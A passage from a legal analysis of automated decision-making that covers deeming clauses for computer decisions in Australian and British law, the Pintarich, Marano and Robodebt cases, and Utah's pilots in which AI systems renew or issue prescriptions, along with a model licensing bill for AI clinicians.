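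*Good decision making*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, argues that a lack of human oversight could still make the department's use of such a system unlawful. Parliament passed the clause in 1998, when the computers in question applied rules that someone had written. The department has been reluctant to describe its computers as decision-makers. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the legal reform charity JUSTICE, gives the department's position that it does not make automated decisions and uses automation only for rules-based steps.

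The rules on correcting mistakes also predate the idea that a computer could make decisions. Officials can revise a benefit decision at any time if it arose from "official error", which the regulations define as an error by an officer that nobody outside the department helped to cause. Read literally, this definition might exclude an error that only the computer made. A tribunal would have good reason to attribute the error to the officer responsible for the computer, since claimants would otherwise lose a remedy merely because the department had automated the work.

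Australian legislation states this legal fiction explicitly. HWL Ebsworth's *Automated decision making and administrative law* (2021), a law firm's presentation, quotes section 6A, which lets the Secretary arrange to use computer programs "under the Secretary's control" for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions. The next subsection treats a decision made by such a program as the Secretary's. The Migration Act has had a similar clause since 2001, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. In 2012 a senator asked what allowed the government to rely on a program for SkillSelect, its system for inviting skilled workers to apply for visas. The official answer was section 495A of that Act, according to Parliament of Australia's *Question Taken on Notice* (2012).

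The person who controls a program can be different from the person the law treats as making the decision. The *National Health Act 1953* (AustLII) allows a program under the Secretary's control to act on the Minister's behalf. In any of these statutes, "control" is easy to interpret for a program that checks whether an applicant is over 18. It is harder to say who controls a program that has learned its own criteria from past cases, even if a minister can switch it off.

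Deeming clauses also leave other limits on official power in place. Some statutes give an official discretion to decide each case on its merits, and replacing that discretion with an inflexible rule is unlawful. An Australian parliamentary committee raised this objection to plans for automated migration decisions, according to iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity*. Section 495A treats the computer's output as an official's decision, but the computer still considers only what its program includes.

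Other powers belong to the Minister alone. Section 351 of the Migration Act, reproduced on the free legal database AustLII, let the Minister replace a tribunal's decision with a more generous one, but required the Minister to exercise this power "personally". In *Davis* (2023), the High Court of Australia considered a policy under which officials decided which requests were unusual enough to show the Minister. The court ruled for two people whose requests never reached the Minister, because the officials had in effect exercised the Minister's power. *Hearsay*, a Queensland lawyers' journal, treats the case as a reminder that some powers cannot be passed to anyone else. A computer that sorted the requests would cause the same problem, even if the Minister personally signed every decision on the requests it passed on.

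In practice, the Australian government has used computers mainly where a mistake is less likely to harm the applicant. The Koala News' *Home Affairs confirms computer assisted processing used in student visa system* reports that, according to the Department of Home Affairs, automation contributes to decisions to grant visas, but a human officer makes every decision to refuse one.

### The letter that was not a decision

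In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to decide whether a government letter counted as a decision. Joseph Pintarich owed about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the Australian Taxation Office to cancel the interest. An official, Ian Celantano, discussed the request with both men, then typed some details into a computer template for bulk letters.

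The letter that came out said the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by January 30, 2015, a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich used the letter to get a bank loan and paid the sum in full. The tax office later claimed most of the interest anyway.

Celantano testified that he had not read the letter before it went out and did not know how the sentence about interest had got into it. He had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the office considered the interest. He also thought, wrongly, that he lacked authority to cancel so much interest.

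All three appeal judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant that the lump sum would settle the whole debt. But two held that there had been no decision to cancel the interest. In their view, a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a "mental process" and then express it outwardly, and nobody had reached the conclusion expressed in the letter.

Justice Kerr, who dissented, thought the majority had taken its test from the wrong kind of case. In that case, everyone agreed that a refugee tribunal member had made up his mind, and they disputed only when his decision became final. Kerr would have asked whether the letter came out of the agency's normal work and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail this test, but Celantano was doing his job and had authority to cancel the interest.

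Kerr compared the letter to one that an official dictates, a typist gets wrong, and the official signs without reading. No one would deny that the official had made a decision. A court's order also binds people until someone corrects it, even when it does not express what the judge intended. And the tax office itself accepted that part of the letter was valid, the part that gave Pintarich until January 30 to pay.

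The majority reasonably worried that if every official-looking letter were a decision, a faulty template could cancel large debts that no one had considered cancelling. But the law can already treat a decision as invalid if it contains a serious enough legal error. The tax office chose not to make that argument and relied instead on what its own official had been thinking, which Pintarich and his bank had no way of knowing.

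The majority conceded that the outcome might seem unfair but thought the situation would rarely arise. Kerr doubted that it would be rare, given how much officials already relied on automated systems, and warned that the usual idea of a decision might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018). A journal article on the case, *‘It is a bad look’*, takes its title from a senior tax official's description of the office's position.

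Under a clause like section 6A, a court would almost certainly not apply the majority's test to a program set up to make decisions. If every decision required a mental process, no program could make one and the clause would be useless. Even with such a clause, Pintarich might have lost, because the tax office had set up its template system to write letters. A clause that covers programs used for making decisions might not cover one that appears to have made a decision by accident.

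### Tax notices that no officer sent

Unlike Pintarich, British taxpayers have argued in court that a computer's notices did not count as an officer's acts. If the courts agreed, the taxpayers would owe no penalty for ignoring the notices.

HMRC can require a person to file a tax return by a notice "given to him by an officer of the Board", which means an HMRC officer. Without a valid notice there is no duty to file and no penalty for filing late. In *Khan Properties* (2017), a tribunal judge concluded that a different kind of penalty was invalid because a computer had imposed it, when the statute said an authorised officer could do so. Other taxpayers soon benefited from similar reasoning, and in two 2018 cases a tribunal held that a notice to file had to come from a particular, identifiable officer.

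The Upper Tribunal's *HMRC v Rogers and Shaw* (2019) reversed those two decisions after hearing how HMRC sends its notices:

1. A team of officers writes criteria for who must file a return and keeps them up to date.
2. HMRC's computers search its database for taxpayers who meet the criteria.
3. Officers check a sample of 200 cases.
4. HMRC sends the digital notices itself, and a contractor posts the paper ones.

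The judges held that a notice needs an officer's authority but doesn't have to name the officer. HMRC's officers had given that authority by choosing the criteria. They did not have to select each taxpayer or post the letters themselves.

This is a sensible place to draw the line, because no judgement remained to be made once the officers had set the criteria. But it left HMRC having to prove that an officer had been involved. Peter Marano did not file his 2012/13 return on time, and HMRC eventually assessed his tax at £5.7 million and charged penalties, including one of £574,422. He challenged HMRC to prove an officer's involvement. HMRC produced microfiche and computer records showing that the notice had gone out, but no evidence of who had authorised it. The Upper Tribunal considered this insufficient and would have allowed his appeal.

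Marano lost because Parliament had changed the law while his case was under way. Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020 provides that HMRC may do anything a tax statute allows an officer to do, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise", with the same effect as if an officer had done it. The section also "is treated as always having been in force". Under this second fiction, a judge has to treat a 2013 notice as if the 2020 law had already applied to it.

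In *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), the Court of Appeal confirmed that HMRC no longer has to prove an officer's involvement, provided that the notice really came from HMRC. The judges pointed to an exception in the section for taxpayers who had won on this ground before March 11, 2020, and whose victories still stood on that date. Parliament would not have needed to protect those victories if the section had left the old requirement in place. The exception did not apply to Marano because his first ruling came in April 2020 and went against him.

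Ministers had announced the change on October 31, 2019, less than three weeks before the hearing in *Rogers and Shaw*. HMRC called it a technical clarification under which "nothing will change for taxpayers". That fairly describes the duty to file, which most people assumed they had when a notice arrived. It is less fair to someone in Marano's position, who lost the right to make HMRC prove its case after he had relied on that right.

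Retrospective deeming is easier to defend in Marano's case than in the response to *Adams*. Marano did not dispute that the notices came from HMRC, and he could still appeal against the penalties on other grounds. The law on custody orders, by contrast, is meant to make past imprisonment lawful and take away compensation for it.

The Court of Appeal also put a limit on section 103 that its wording does not contain. Lady Justice Asplin noted that both sides agreed HMRC had no computers that make decisions themselves, and wrote that the section "is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence". The court expressly left open whether the section would cover a process with no human involvement at all. Her remark about AI was not necessary to decide the case, so a later court need not follow it. But HMRC would be taking a risk if it let an AI agent choose whom to penalise and relied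 on section 103 to make the penalties valid.

### Robodebt and the missing checks

Australia's Robodebt scheme is probably the best-known failure of automated government, but it did not fail because of a deeming clause. The scheme, automated in 2016, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The tax office's data generally showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year, so the system spread the total evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as real income.

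Suppose a student earned $26,000 from July to December, then lost the job and claimed benefits from January to June, reporting no income. The system would average the $26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 a fortnight. It would then use that figure as the student's income while on benefits and calculate a debt that the student did not owe.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no proper basis for a debt of this kind against Deanna Amato, a former student. Although section 6A could make the program's decision the Secretary's, an average was still not evidence of what anyone had earned in a particular fortnight. The decision would have been just as unlawful if the Secretary had done the same calculation on paper.

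Removing people from the process made the error far more damaging. Staff had previously investigated mismatches case by case and could ask employers for pay records. The new system wrote to recipients telling them to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, or could not find payslips from several years earlier, it used the average. The department had been reviewing about 20,000 of these cases a year, and at its height the scheme started roughly that many each week.

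Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the scheme, reported in July 2023 that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm. The scheme also failed to save money. By the commission's figures, it cost about $971 million and recovered or saved about $406 million. The Federal Court had found in 2021 that the government wrongly claimed at least $1.7 billion from some 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another $475 million in compensation.

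The department put people back into parts of the process from 2017, but this did not stop the mistake, and it kept averaging people's incomes until late 2019. Staff who have to follow an unlawful rule will apply it more slowly than a computer, and some may object, but the resulting debts are still unlawful.

### Reasons and review when nobody decided

Neither British nor Australian judges recognise a general duty to give reasons for public decisions, although in Britain fairness often requires public bodies to give them. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords allowed the Home Secretary to have junior ministers decide how long prisoners with mandatory life sentences must serve before release, but held that the prisoners were entitled to know the reasons.

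Statutes go further. A British benefit claimant who receives a decision without reasons can generally ask for them in writing within a month. Under Australia's Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, a person affected by many kinds of federal decision can demand a statement of the reasons, the findings of fact and the evidence behind them. That right applies only if there is a "decision", so the majority's test in *Pintarich* could do more harm here. If a computer's output isn't a decision because nobody thought about it, the recipient may have no right to reasons and no decision to challenge.

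Deeming clauses help with this problem. Because section 6A treats the program's decision as the Secretary's, a claimant can challenge it like any other decision by the Secretary. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* (2024) lists separate provisions for changes to payments "by computer", and adverse changes are open to review too.

The clauses that treat a computer's decision as the Secretary's do not supply reasons for it. When a program applies written rules, an official can give the rule and the facts that the program used, which is often a better explanation than a busy human would have written. When a program has learned from data, an official may be able to offer only a plausible account written afterwards. The Secretary has no thoughts about the decision to report, and an official who invents some is vouching for something that nobody knows,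 much as people did when they signed mortgage affidavits in bulk.

Tribunal review can make up for some of this. In a British benefit appeal, or before Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, a human considers the claim afresh and gives reasons. The claimant then gets a real decision, but has to go to the trouble of asking for it, and people who are ill or short of money are the least likely to ask.

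Reviewing individual decisions also does little to correct a fault that affects everyone. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on Australia's review tribunal, ruled in several Robodebt cases that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The rulings were not public, and the department did not appeal them but kept sending demands to other people for more than two years.

A court can review the rule that an automated system applies. Universal credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, adjusts payments each month to what the claimant earned. If payday fell on a weekend and the employer paid early, the system could count two months' wages in one period and none in the next. Four single mothers lost money as a result. In *Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that it was irrational for the government not to have fixed the problem, even though that meant changing an automated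 system. Because the fault was in the rule, nobody had to establish what any official had thought about the four women.

Reformers in both countries have focused on making such rules visible. The Robodebt commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, under which departments would tell people plainly when they use automation, give them a clear route to review, and publish the rules so that independent experts can check them. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit these systems. Australia's Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework in November 2024. Separately, from December 10, 2026, Australian privacy law will require many organisations, including federal agencies, to disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they automate.

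Britain requires central government departments to publish records of many of the algorithmic tools they use. A bill that Lord Clement-Jones introduced in 2024 would also have required public bodies to assess the effects of such systems before using them, but the government did not back it. In September 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales included automated decisions by public bodies in its new programme of work. Publishing the program's rules would have exposed the averaging in Robodebt to any welfare lawyer who read them, but publication would help much less with a system that learned its rules from data.

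## Licensing AI systems to do a clinician's work

A department that automates its benefit decisions is still responsible for them because the power to decide belongs to the department. In medicine, that power belongs mainly to individuals. American states license doctors, nurses and pharmacists individually, and licensing authorities can punish them for poor care. Patients can also sue them for malpractice, meaning care worse than a reasonably careful practitioner would have provided.

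Congress could allow software to prescribe by defining an AI system as a prescriber. A state could instead agree not to enforce its rules against a particular company, or create a new kind of licence. Most of the evidence so far comes from Utah, which chose not to enforce.

### Defining AI as a prescriber

Federal law lets a pharmacist dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer it, and mostly leaves the licensing to the states. In January 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced H.R. 238, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). According to its official title, the bill would "clarify" that AI "can qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs". The state involved would have to authorise the system, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, would have to approve,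 clear or authorise it.

The word "clarify" implies that existing law might already allow this. If a state licensed an AI system to prescribe, the system would arguably be a practitioner "licensed by law" even if Congress did nothing. The bill would remove that doubt, but it would also require the FDA's agreement.

A federal definition would leave the states to set most of a prescriber's duties, including examining the patient, keeping records and answering to a licensing authority. A state that authorised AI prescribing without assigning those duties would leave the same gap as Florida's traffic clause, which makes the driving system the operator but does not specify who receives a traffic ticket. The bill probably would not cover opioids and other controlled substances, because a separate federal statute governs them and its regulations require an individual practitioner. An earlier version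 failed in the previous Congress, and this one will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

In October 2025 two Utah agencies, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the Division of Professional Licensing, signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant. The Utah Department of Commerce's January 2026 announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, called Doctronic's system "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills".

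The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic use its system to authorise renewals for 12 months. All parties have signed the agreement, although its heading still includes the word "draft". The Division promises not to take action over unlicensed practice as long as the company keeps to the agreement.

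The waiver in the agreement also includes some deeming clauses. If the system follows the steps in Doctronic's proposal, it is treated as complying with the Utah telehealth statute's rules on documenting a patient's history and referring patients elsewhere when needed. The agreement also exempts the system from a human telehealth provider's duty to create medical records and make them available to patients.

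A renewal works like this:

1. The patient opens a free account, proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
3. The system asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
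4. It applies clinical guidelines, then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.
5. The pharmacist receives a renewal marked as coming from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The system can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it can renew only drugs on an approved list of about 190. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

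The agreement reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors check every renewal afterwards. From then on, they check a sample of 5–10% each month.

The state has since made the first phase stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 in each group of drugs before that group can advance. This is a clear improvement, since 250 renewals of cholesterol pills are little evidence of how the system handles blood thinners.

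The signed agreement lists how often doctors agree with the system as a benchmark but does not set a passing mark. Utah set one in a later agreement with Legion Health, whose chatbot renews some psychiatric prescriptions. Legion's system must reach more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and 99% over the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

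### The doctor named on the prescription

Every prescription in Utah's pilots is issued under a human doctor's name and licence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells patients that licensed professionals "carry responsibility for what the tool does" and that their licensing standards "are untouched".

The signed Doctronic agreement contradicts this. In it, the Division promises not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor who relies on the system "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient or another healthcare provider. If the system improperly renews a prescription under that doctor's name, the Division won't discipline the doctor for it.

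Doctronic wanted this protection for a practical reason: few doctors would put their name to thousands of decisions they never saw if they could lose their licence over one bad one. But a doctor's name on a prescription is worth having largely because the doctor's licence is at risk. Philip Jackson, the lawyer whose signature a debt collector's computer printed on a million letters a year, had lent out his name in much the same way. Utah's arrangement is more honest, because the pharmacist knows that the renewal came from an AI system.

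The protection probably matters little in the first phase, because a doctor reviews each renewal and so does more than lend their name. It matters much more once renewals go to the pharmacy before any doctor sees them.

Patients can still sue, as the agreement says more than once, and the protection for named doctors covers only discipline by the Division. But the agreement did not expressly forbid a company to try to limit lawsuits through its terms of service. Four months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) reported that Doctronic's terms claimed the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also denied that any doctor–patient relationship existed and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

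The office proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and exempting renewals from the other two terms. It reasoned that the company was, in effect, exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims. Courts in many states might have refused to enforce the terms anyway, but a patient who read them might never have called a lawyer. The office now says that companies in the pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. They must also insure themselves against malpractice claims involving AI or set aside money to cover them.

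Suppose a patient takes apixaban, which prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. The system renews the drug without finding out that the patient's kidneys have deteriorated since the last blood test. If the patient then has a serious bleed, a malpractice claim against Doctronic would probably depend on whether a reasonable prescriber would have insisted on a recent kidney test. The patient could also sue the named doctor, who might reply that they had never treated the patient. The state could end Doctronic's agreement at any time, but if the renewal came after the first phase, probably nobody would lose a medical licence.

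### Results from the first five months

Utah published the first five months of results in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The system passed the other 28% to a doctor, TechTarget reported.

Multiplying these figures gives six or seven cases in every 100 in which the system recommended a renewal that the reviewing doctor disagreed with. In the second phase, such renewals would reach the pharmacy before a doctor saw them.

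The disagreements between the system and its reviewers may be less serious than they sound, because doctors also disagree with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reported that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed among themselves, and that the system generally erred on the side of caution. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analysed the disagreements and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk".

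Doctronic also used its own doctors to review its system. They checked recommendations the system had already made, which may have made them more likely to agree. The state has since commissioned an independent review.

Even with better reviewers, the clean safety record couldn't show how the system would do alone, because a doctor approved each renewal before it went out. The pilot is also too small to detect rare harms. As a rule of thumb, if none of *n* patients suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. For 250 patients, that is 1.2%, or about one patient in 80. Even if none of 1,250 patients were seriously harmed, the true rate could still be one in 400, which would be far too high for a routine refill.

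The agreement rate also measures only whether the system makes the same decisions Doctronic's doctors would. It doesn't show whether patients are healthier, or whether they would have run out of medicine without the service. The office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of the outcome measures for later phases.

Doctronic had little evidence before the launch. Its proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The company's co-chief executive co-wrote the study. Treating a new complaint such as a sore throat is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug for another three months. In March 2026 an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum*, summarised by TechRepublic, credited Utah with meaningful safeguards but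 criticised the limited evidence before launch and the unresolved questions about accountability.

### The medical board's demand

On April 20, 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. They objected that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that refills need a doctor because each one is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works. Without this review, patients may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

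The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the two agencies wrote that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They pointed out that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. They also complained in a footnote that the board should have produced its letter at a public meeting.

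The state was right that there was no emergency, because a doctor was still seeing every renewal. But the board objected to renewals made without a doctor's judgement, which the later phases are meant to allow. The state could not defend those phases by pointing to first-phase safeguards that they were designed to remove.

The board did get some changes. The office removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list, along with butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming. In May it proposed that patients on apixaban and similar drugs answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, see a doctor after about 90 days, and have current laboratory results on file. The board set up a working group on AI, which now meets with the office regularly to discuss new proposals.

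### From refills to first prescriptions

Utah expanded the program in October 2026. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three new pilots. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise plans for women, and Nolla Health's app will prescribe acne treatments to adults who don't already have a prescription. Only Nolla's had begun when the article appeared. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026) reports that the new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

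Nolla's pilot is a larger legal step than Doctronic's. When Doctronic's system renews a prescription, a human clinician has at some point examined the patient and chosen the treatment. Nolla's system does both, using photographs of the patient's face and answers to preset questions. It can choose only approved topical treatments and must turn away anyone who is pregnant or has severe acne.

Nolla's pilot may well be medically safer than the other, because the wrong acne cream usually causes irritation, while the wrong decision about a blood thinner can kill. A regulator who looked only at how much of the doctor's job the software does would wrongly rank Nolla's pilot as the riskier one.

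According to ASCO AI in Oncology, a doctor approves each of Nolla's prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, doctors review the prescriptions daily after the system issues them, and after that they check a weekly sample. The office's published answers describe a somewhat different and in places stricter schedule, in which two doctors approve every prescription at first. They also set a pass mark of at least 95% agreement, with no case in which the system missed a reason to stop. After a severe adverse event, the company has 24 hours to report it and must return to full human review.

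Utah has also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Their work addresses the worst weakness in Doctronic's early data if they see complete records and can publish their findings. They may have a heavy workload, because the state asked the medical board in its slides for help with about 40 more proposals.

### A licence for the company

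A waiver suits an experiment, but a state that wants AI clinicians permanently needs a different legal arrangement. One long-term model in Utah's slides resembles a doctor's career. The FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor the system through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would supervise it from then on.

The Cicero Institute, an American policy organisation, has drafted a full statute called *The AI Medical Services Act*. The January 2026 version would create a licence for an "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider", which is the company rather than the AI system. The most advanced licence would let the company's system diagnose, treat and prescribe without a human supervising each case, though it could not prescribe controlled substances.

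The bill assigns most of a doctor's duties to someone:

| Part of the doctor's role | What happens to it under the model bill |
|---|---|
| Privacy and confidentiality | The company owes them as a "deemed" healthcare provider |
| Loyalty to the patient | The company must act solely in the patient's best clinical interest |
| Competent care | The company must meet the standard of a reasonable human in the same specialty |
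| Paying for malpractice | The company must carry insurance and post a bond; the bill caps some damages during the trial period |
| Professional discipline | A new board can fine the company or take away its licence |
| Overseeing clinical safety | A licensed doctor serves as medical director, but isn't liable for the system's output merely by holding the post |
| Vouching for official filings | A named human official certifies them |

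The deeming clause makes the company a healthcare provider only for state laws on privacy, credentials, payment and professional accountability and federal laws that defer to the states on who counts as a provider. It doesn't make the company a provider for Medicare or Medicaid, the main public insurance programs. A British judge would expect this kind of list after *Fowler*, and it leaves an American court less to guess about.

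The human standard of care is the best part of the bill. Once a patient reasonably relies on the system for a healthcare decision, a provider–patient relationship exists, and the company owes the patient the duties that come with it. Doctronic had tried to deny this in its terms of service. In the apixaban case, the patient's lawyer could argue that a careful doctor would have asked for a kidney test, without first having to argue about whether software can practise medicine.

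During the trial period, which lasts up to two years, the bill caps damages for non-economic harm such as pain and disability, at an amount each state would choose. The cap applies only if the company substantially complied with the act and obtained informed consent, and it does not apply to gross negligence or recklessness. Many states already cap these damages for human doctors. A retired patient who suffers a bleed has no lost wages to claim, so the cap could remove much of the compensation. The cap also applies when the system is least proven, so early patients would bear some of the losses from testing it.

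The new board would have exclusive authority over the licensed companies. No other board could discipline a person in a way that restricted the lawful use of those companies' services, so the medical board could not punish a doctor simply for relying on one. The medical board could still discipline a doctor for independent misconduct. In practice, reliance and misconduct will be hard to separate, since a doctor who accepts a bad AI recommendation without thinking has both relied on the service and exercised poor judgement.

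Only one of the new board's eleven seats is reserved for a physician. Four go to people with expertise in fields such as health technology, AI or administration. Any rule that materially restricts what the systems may do needs a two-thirds vote, so those four could block it by voting together. The bill's drafters want to stop doctors from protecting their own market, which is a reasonable concern with any licensing board. But the two-thirds requirement also makes it hard for the board to act on a doctor's warning when it is correct.

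Utah's agreement protects doctors who are named on prescriptions they haven't seen. The model bill lets the company itself issue the order, so it doesn't need that pretence. The company's medical director oversees safety procedures and the rules for passing cases to humans, but holding that post does not count as treating the company's patients. This is fair because the director can't check every case. A director who ignored clear warnings could still be liable for doing so, because the bill only rules out liability that follows automatically from the job.

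A company can also get a licence because the board is slow. If the board doesn't identify missing information within 30 days, the bill treats the application as complete. If the board then fails to decide within 90 days, or 120 if the application needs an ethics review, the company automatically gets a temporary licence. Its named official must first swear, under penalty of perjury, that the company meets the minimum requirements for insurance, safety and reporting. The official could go to prison for lying, but an oath is a poor substitute for the board's review, because people can honestly believe that an unsafe product is safe.

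The bill lets the board limit how many patients a new system treats, but exempts many of the patients most likely to need the system. With a doctor's referral or attestation, patients can use the system despite the limit if they live in an area short of health professionals, have a life-threatening illness or can't see a human clinician in reasonable time. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. In a state like that, the limit might have little effect, and the exempt patients would include some of the sickest.

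Two smaller provisions would cause problems with lawsuits. The company must keep a copy of each version of its system for two years so that investigators can replay a decision, but patients in some states have longer to sue. The bill's own insurance rules allow for late claims, so its drafters evidently expected them. The bill also requires a company with the most advanced licence to tell patients that their provider "is an artificial intelligence system", although it defines the provider as a company. Patients who take the notice literally may not realise that they can sue the company.

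### Access, evidence and accountability

The case for AI clinicians depends on what happens to patients who don't have a human one. The Cicero Institute argues that shortages and long waits already hurt people, so delaying AI clinicians hurts people too. Utah's policy memo cites an estimate that 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider, and another that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking medicines as prescribed. If someone would otherwise stop taking a blood-pressure drug, a slightly imperfect renewal is probably much better than none.

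The memo also makes a fair comparison with ordinary practice, in which doctors often renew prescriptions from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. The office therefore decided not to require Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record. It recommended that the company encourage patients to share the record or have a free video appointment, and ask those who refuse for a reason.

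Part of its reasoning is shaky, though. The memo acknowledges that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's pilot treats, but plays down the risk because the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it also proposes laboratory tests for patients taking apixaban or the blood-pressure drug chlorthalidone, both of which were on the list.

The people who most need help may be the least able to use the service. Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) notes that a patient needs internet access, an account and a photograph of the label, and many patients discover that a prescription has run out only when they reach the pharmacy counter. The American Medical Association and other physician groups have urged caution and want clinicians to remain central to prescribing, according to Medical Economics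 (2026). They have a professional interest in that outcome, but the lack of evidence on benefits weakens the state's case.

Even a strong access argument would not justify every term in these schemes. Faster renewals require a system that can approve them, but they don't require a company to cap its liability at $200, and they probably don't require immunity from discipline for the doctor named on the label. A state could let named doctors rely on the system and still discipline those who knew it was failing and left their names on its prescriptions.

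### States that keep clinical work for humans

Other states have instead restricted the use of AI in clinical work, particularly in mental health. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists there may use AI for administrative work, but the AI may not make therapeutic decisions on its own or communicate with clients as a therapist would. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The same year, Nevada passed a law that bars AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide mental healthcare.

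Texas is more permissive and lets practitioners use AI to help with a diagnosis, but they must review the records it creates. Insurers face similar rules in several states when they use AI to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary.

States differ widely in what they allow. Legion's pilot chatbot renews psychiatric medicines in Utah, while Illinois doesn't let an AI system conduct therapy on its own. But a renewal continues a treatment that a human chose, whereas a therapy session may involve a suicidal person whose state of mind changes within minutes. Illinois therefore has a decent argument for caution, although its ban also prevents supervised trials that could show whether the caution is necessary.

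### When the clinician is also a medical device

States regulate the practice of medicine, and the FDA regulates medical devices. A human doctor is not a device, so regulators rarely had to decide which set of rules governed a clinician. An AI system that diagnoses patients could fall under both sets of rules.

State waivers can't change federal requirements, as the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology. She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device, whether it needed the FDA's permission before the pilot started, and whether only a licensed human may prescribe the treatments. Utah's office says in its published answers that its agreements affect only state law and don't interfere with the FDA. That is correct, but it means the agreements don't resolve Gerke's questions.

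The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

The Cicero Institute's bill is meant to avoid FDA regulation by classifying the work as a professional service instead of a product. It compares AI clinicians to tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself. The comparison has some legal support. In March 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck down an FDA rule that treated such tests as devices, partly on the ground that they are services.

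In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of medical software from the definition of a device, which implies that other kinds are devices. One exemption covers software that advises a health professional who can independently check the basis for its advice, but a system that prescribes directly to patients has no such professional to advise. A state legislature can declare that the system provides a service, but that declaration does not bind the FDA or a federal court. The bill also disclaims any power to authorise what federal law expressly prohibits.

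H.R. 238 would settle the matter for prescribing by requiring approval from both the state and the FDA. Until Congress passes something like it, companies are relying partly on the FDA choosing not to intervene, and a new commissioner could change that. If the FDA decided that a prescribing system was an unapproved device, Utah's promise not to enforce its own licensing law would not protect the company.

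## Clauses that require human supervision or review

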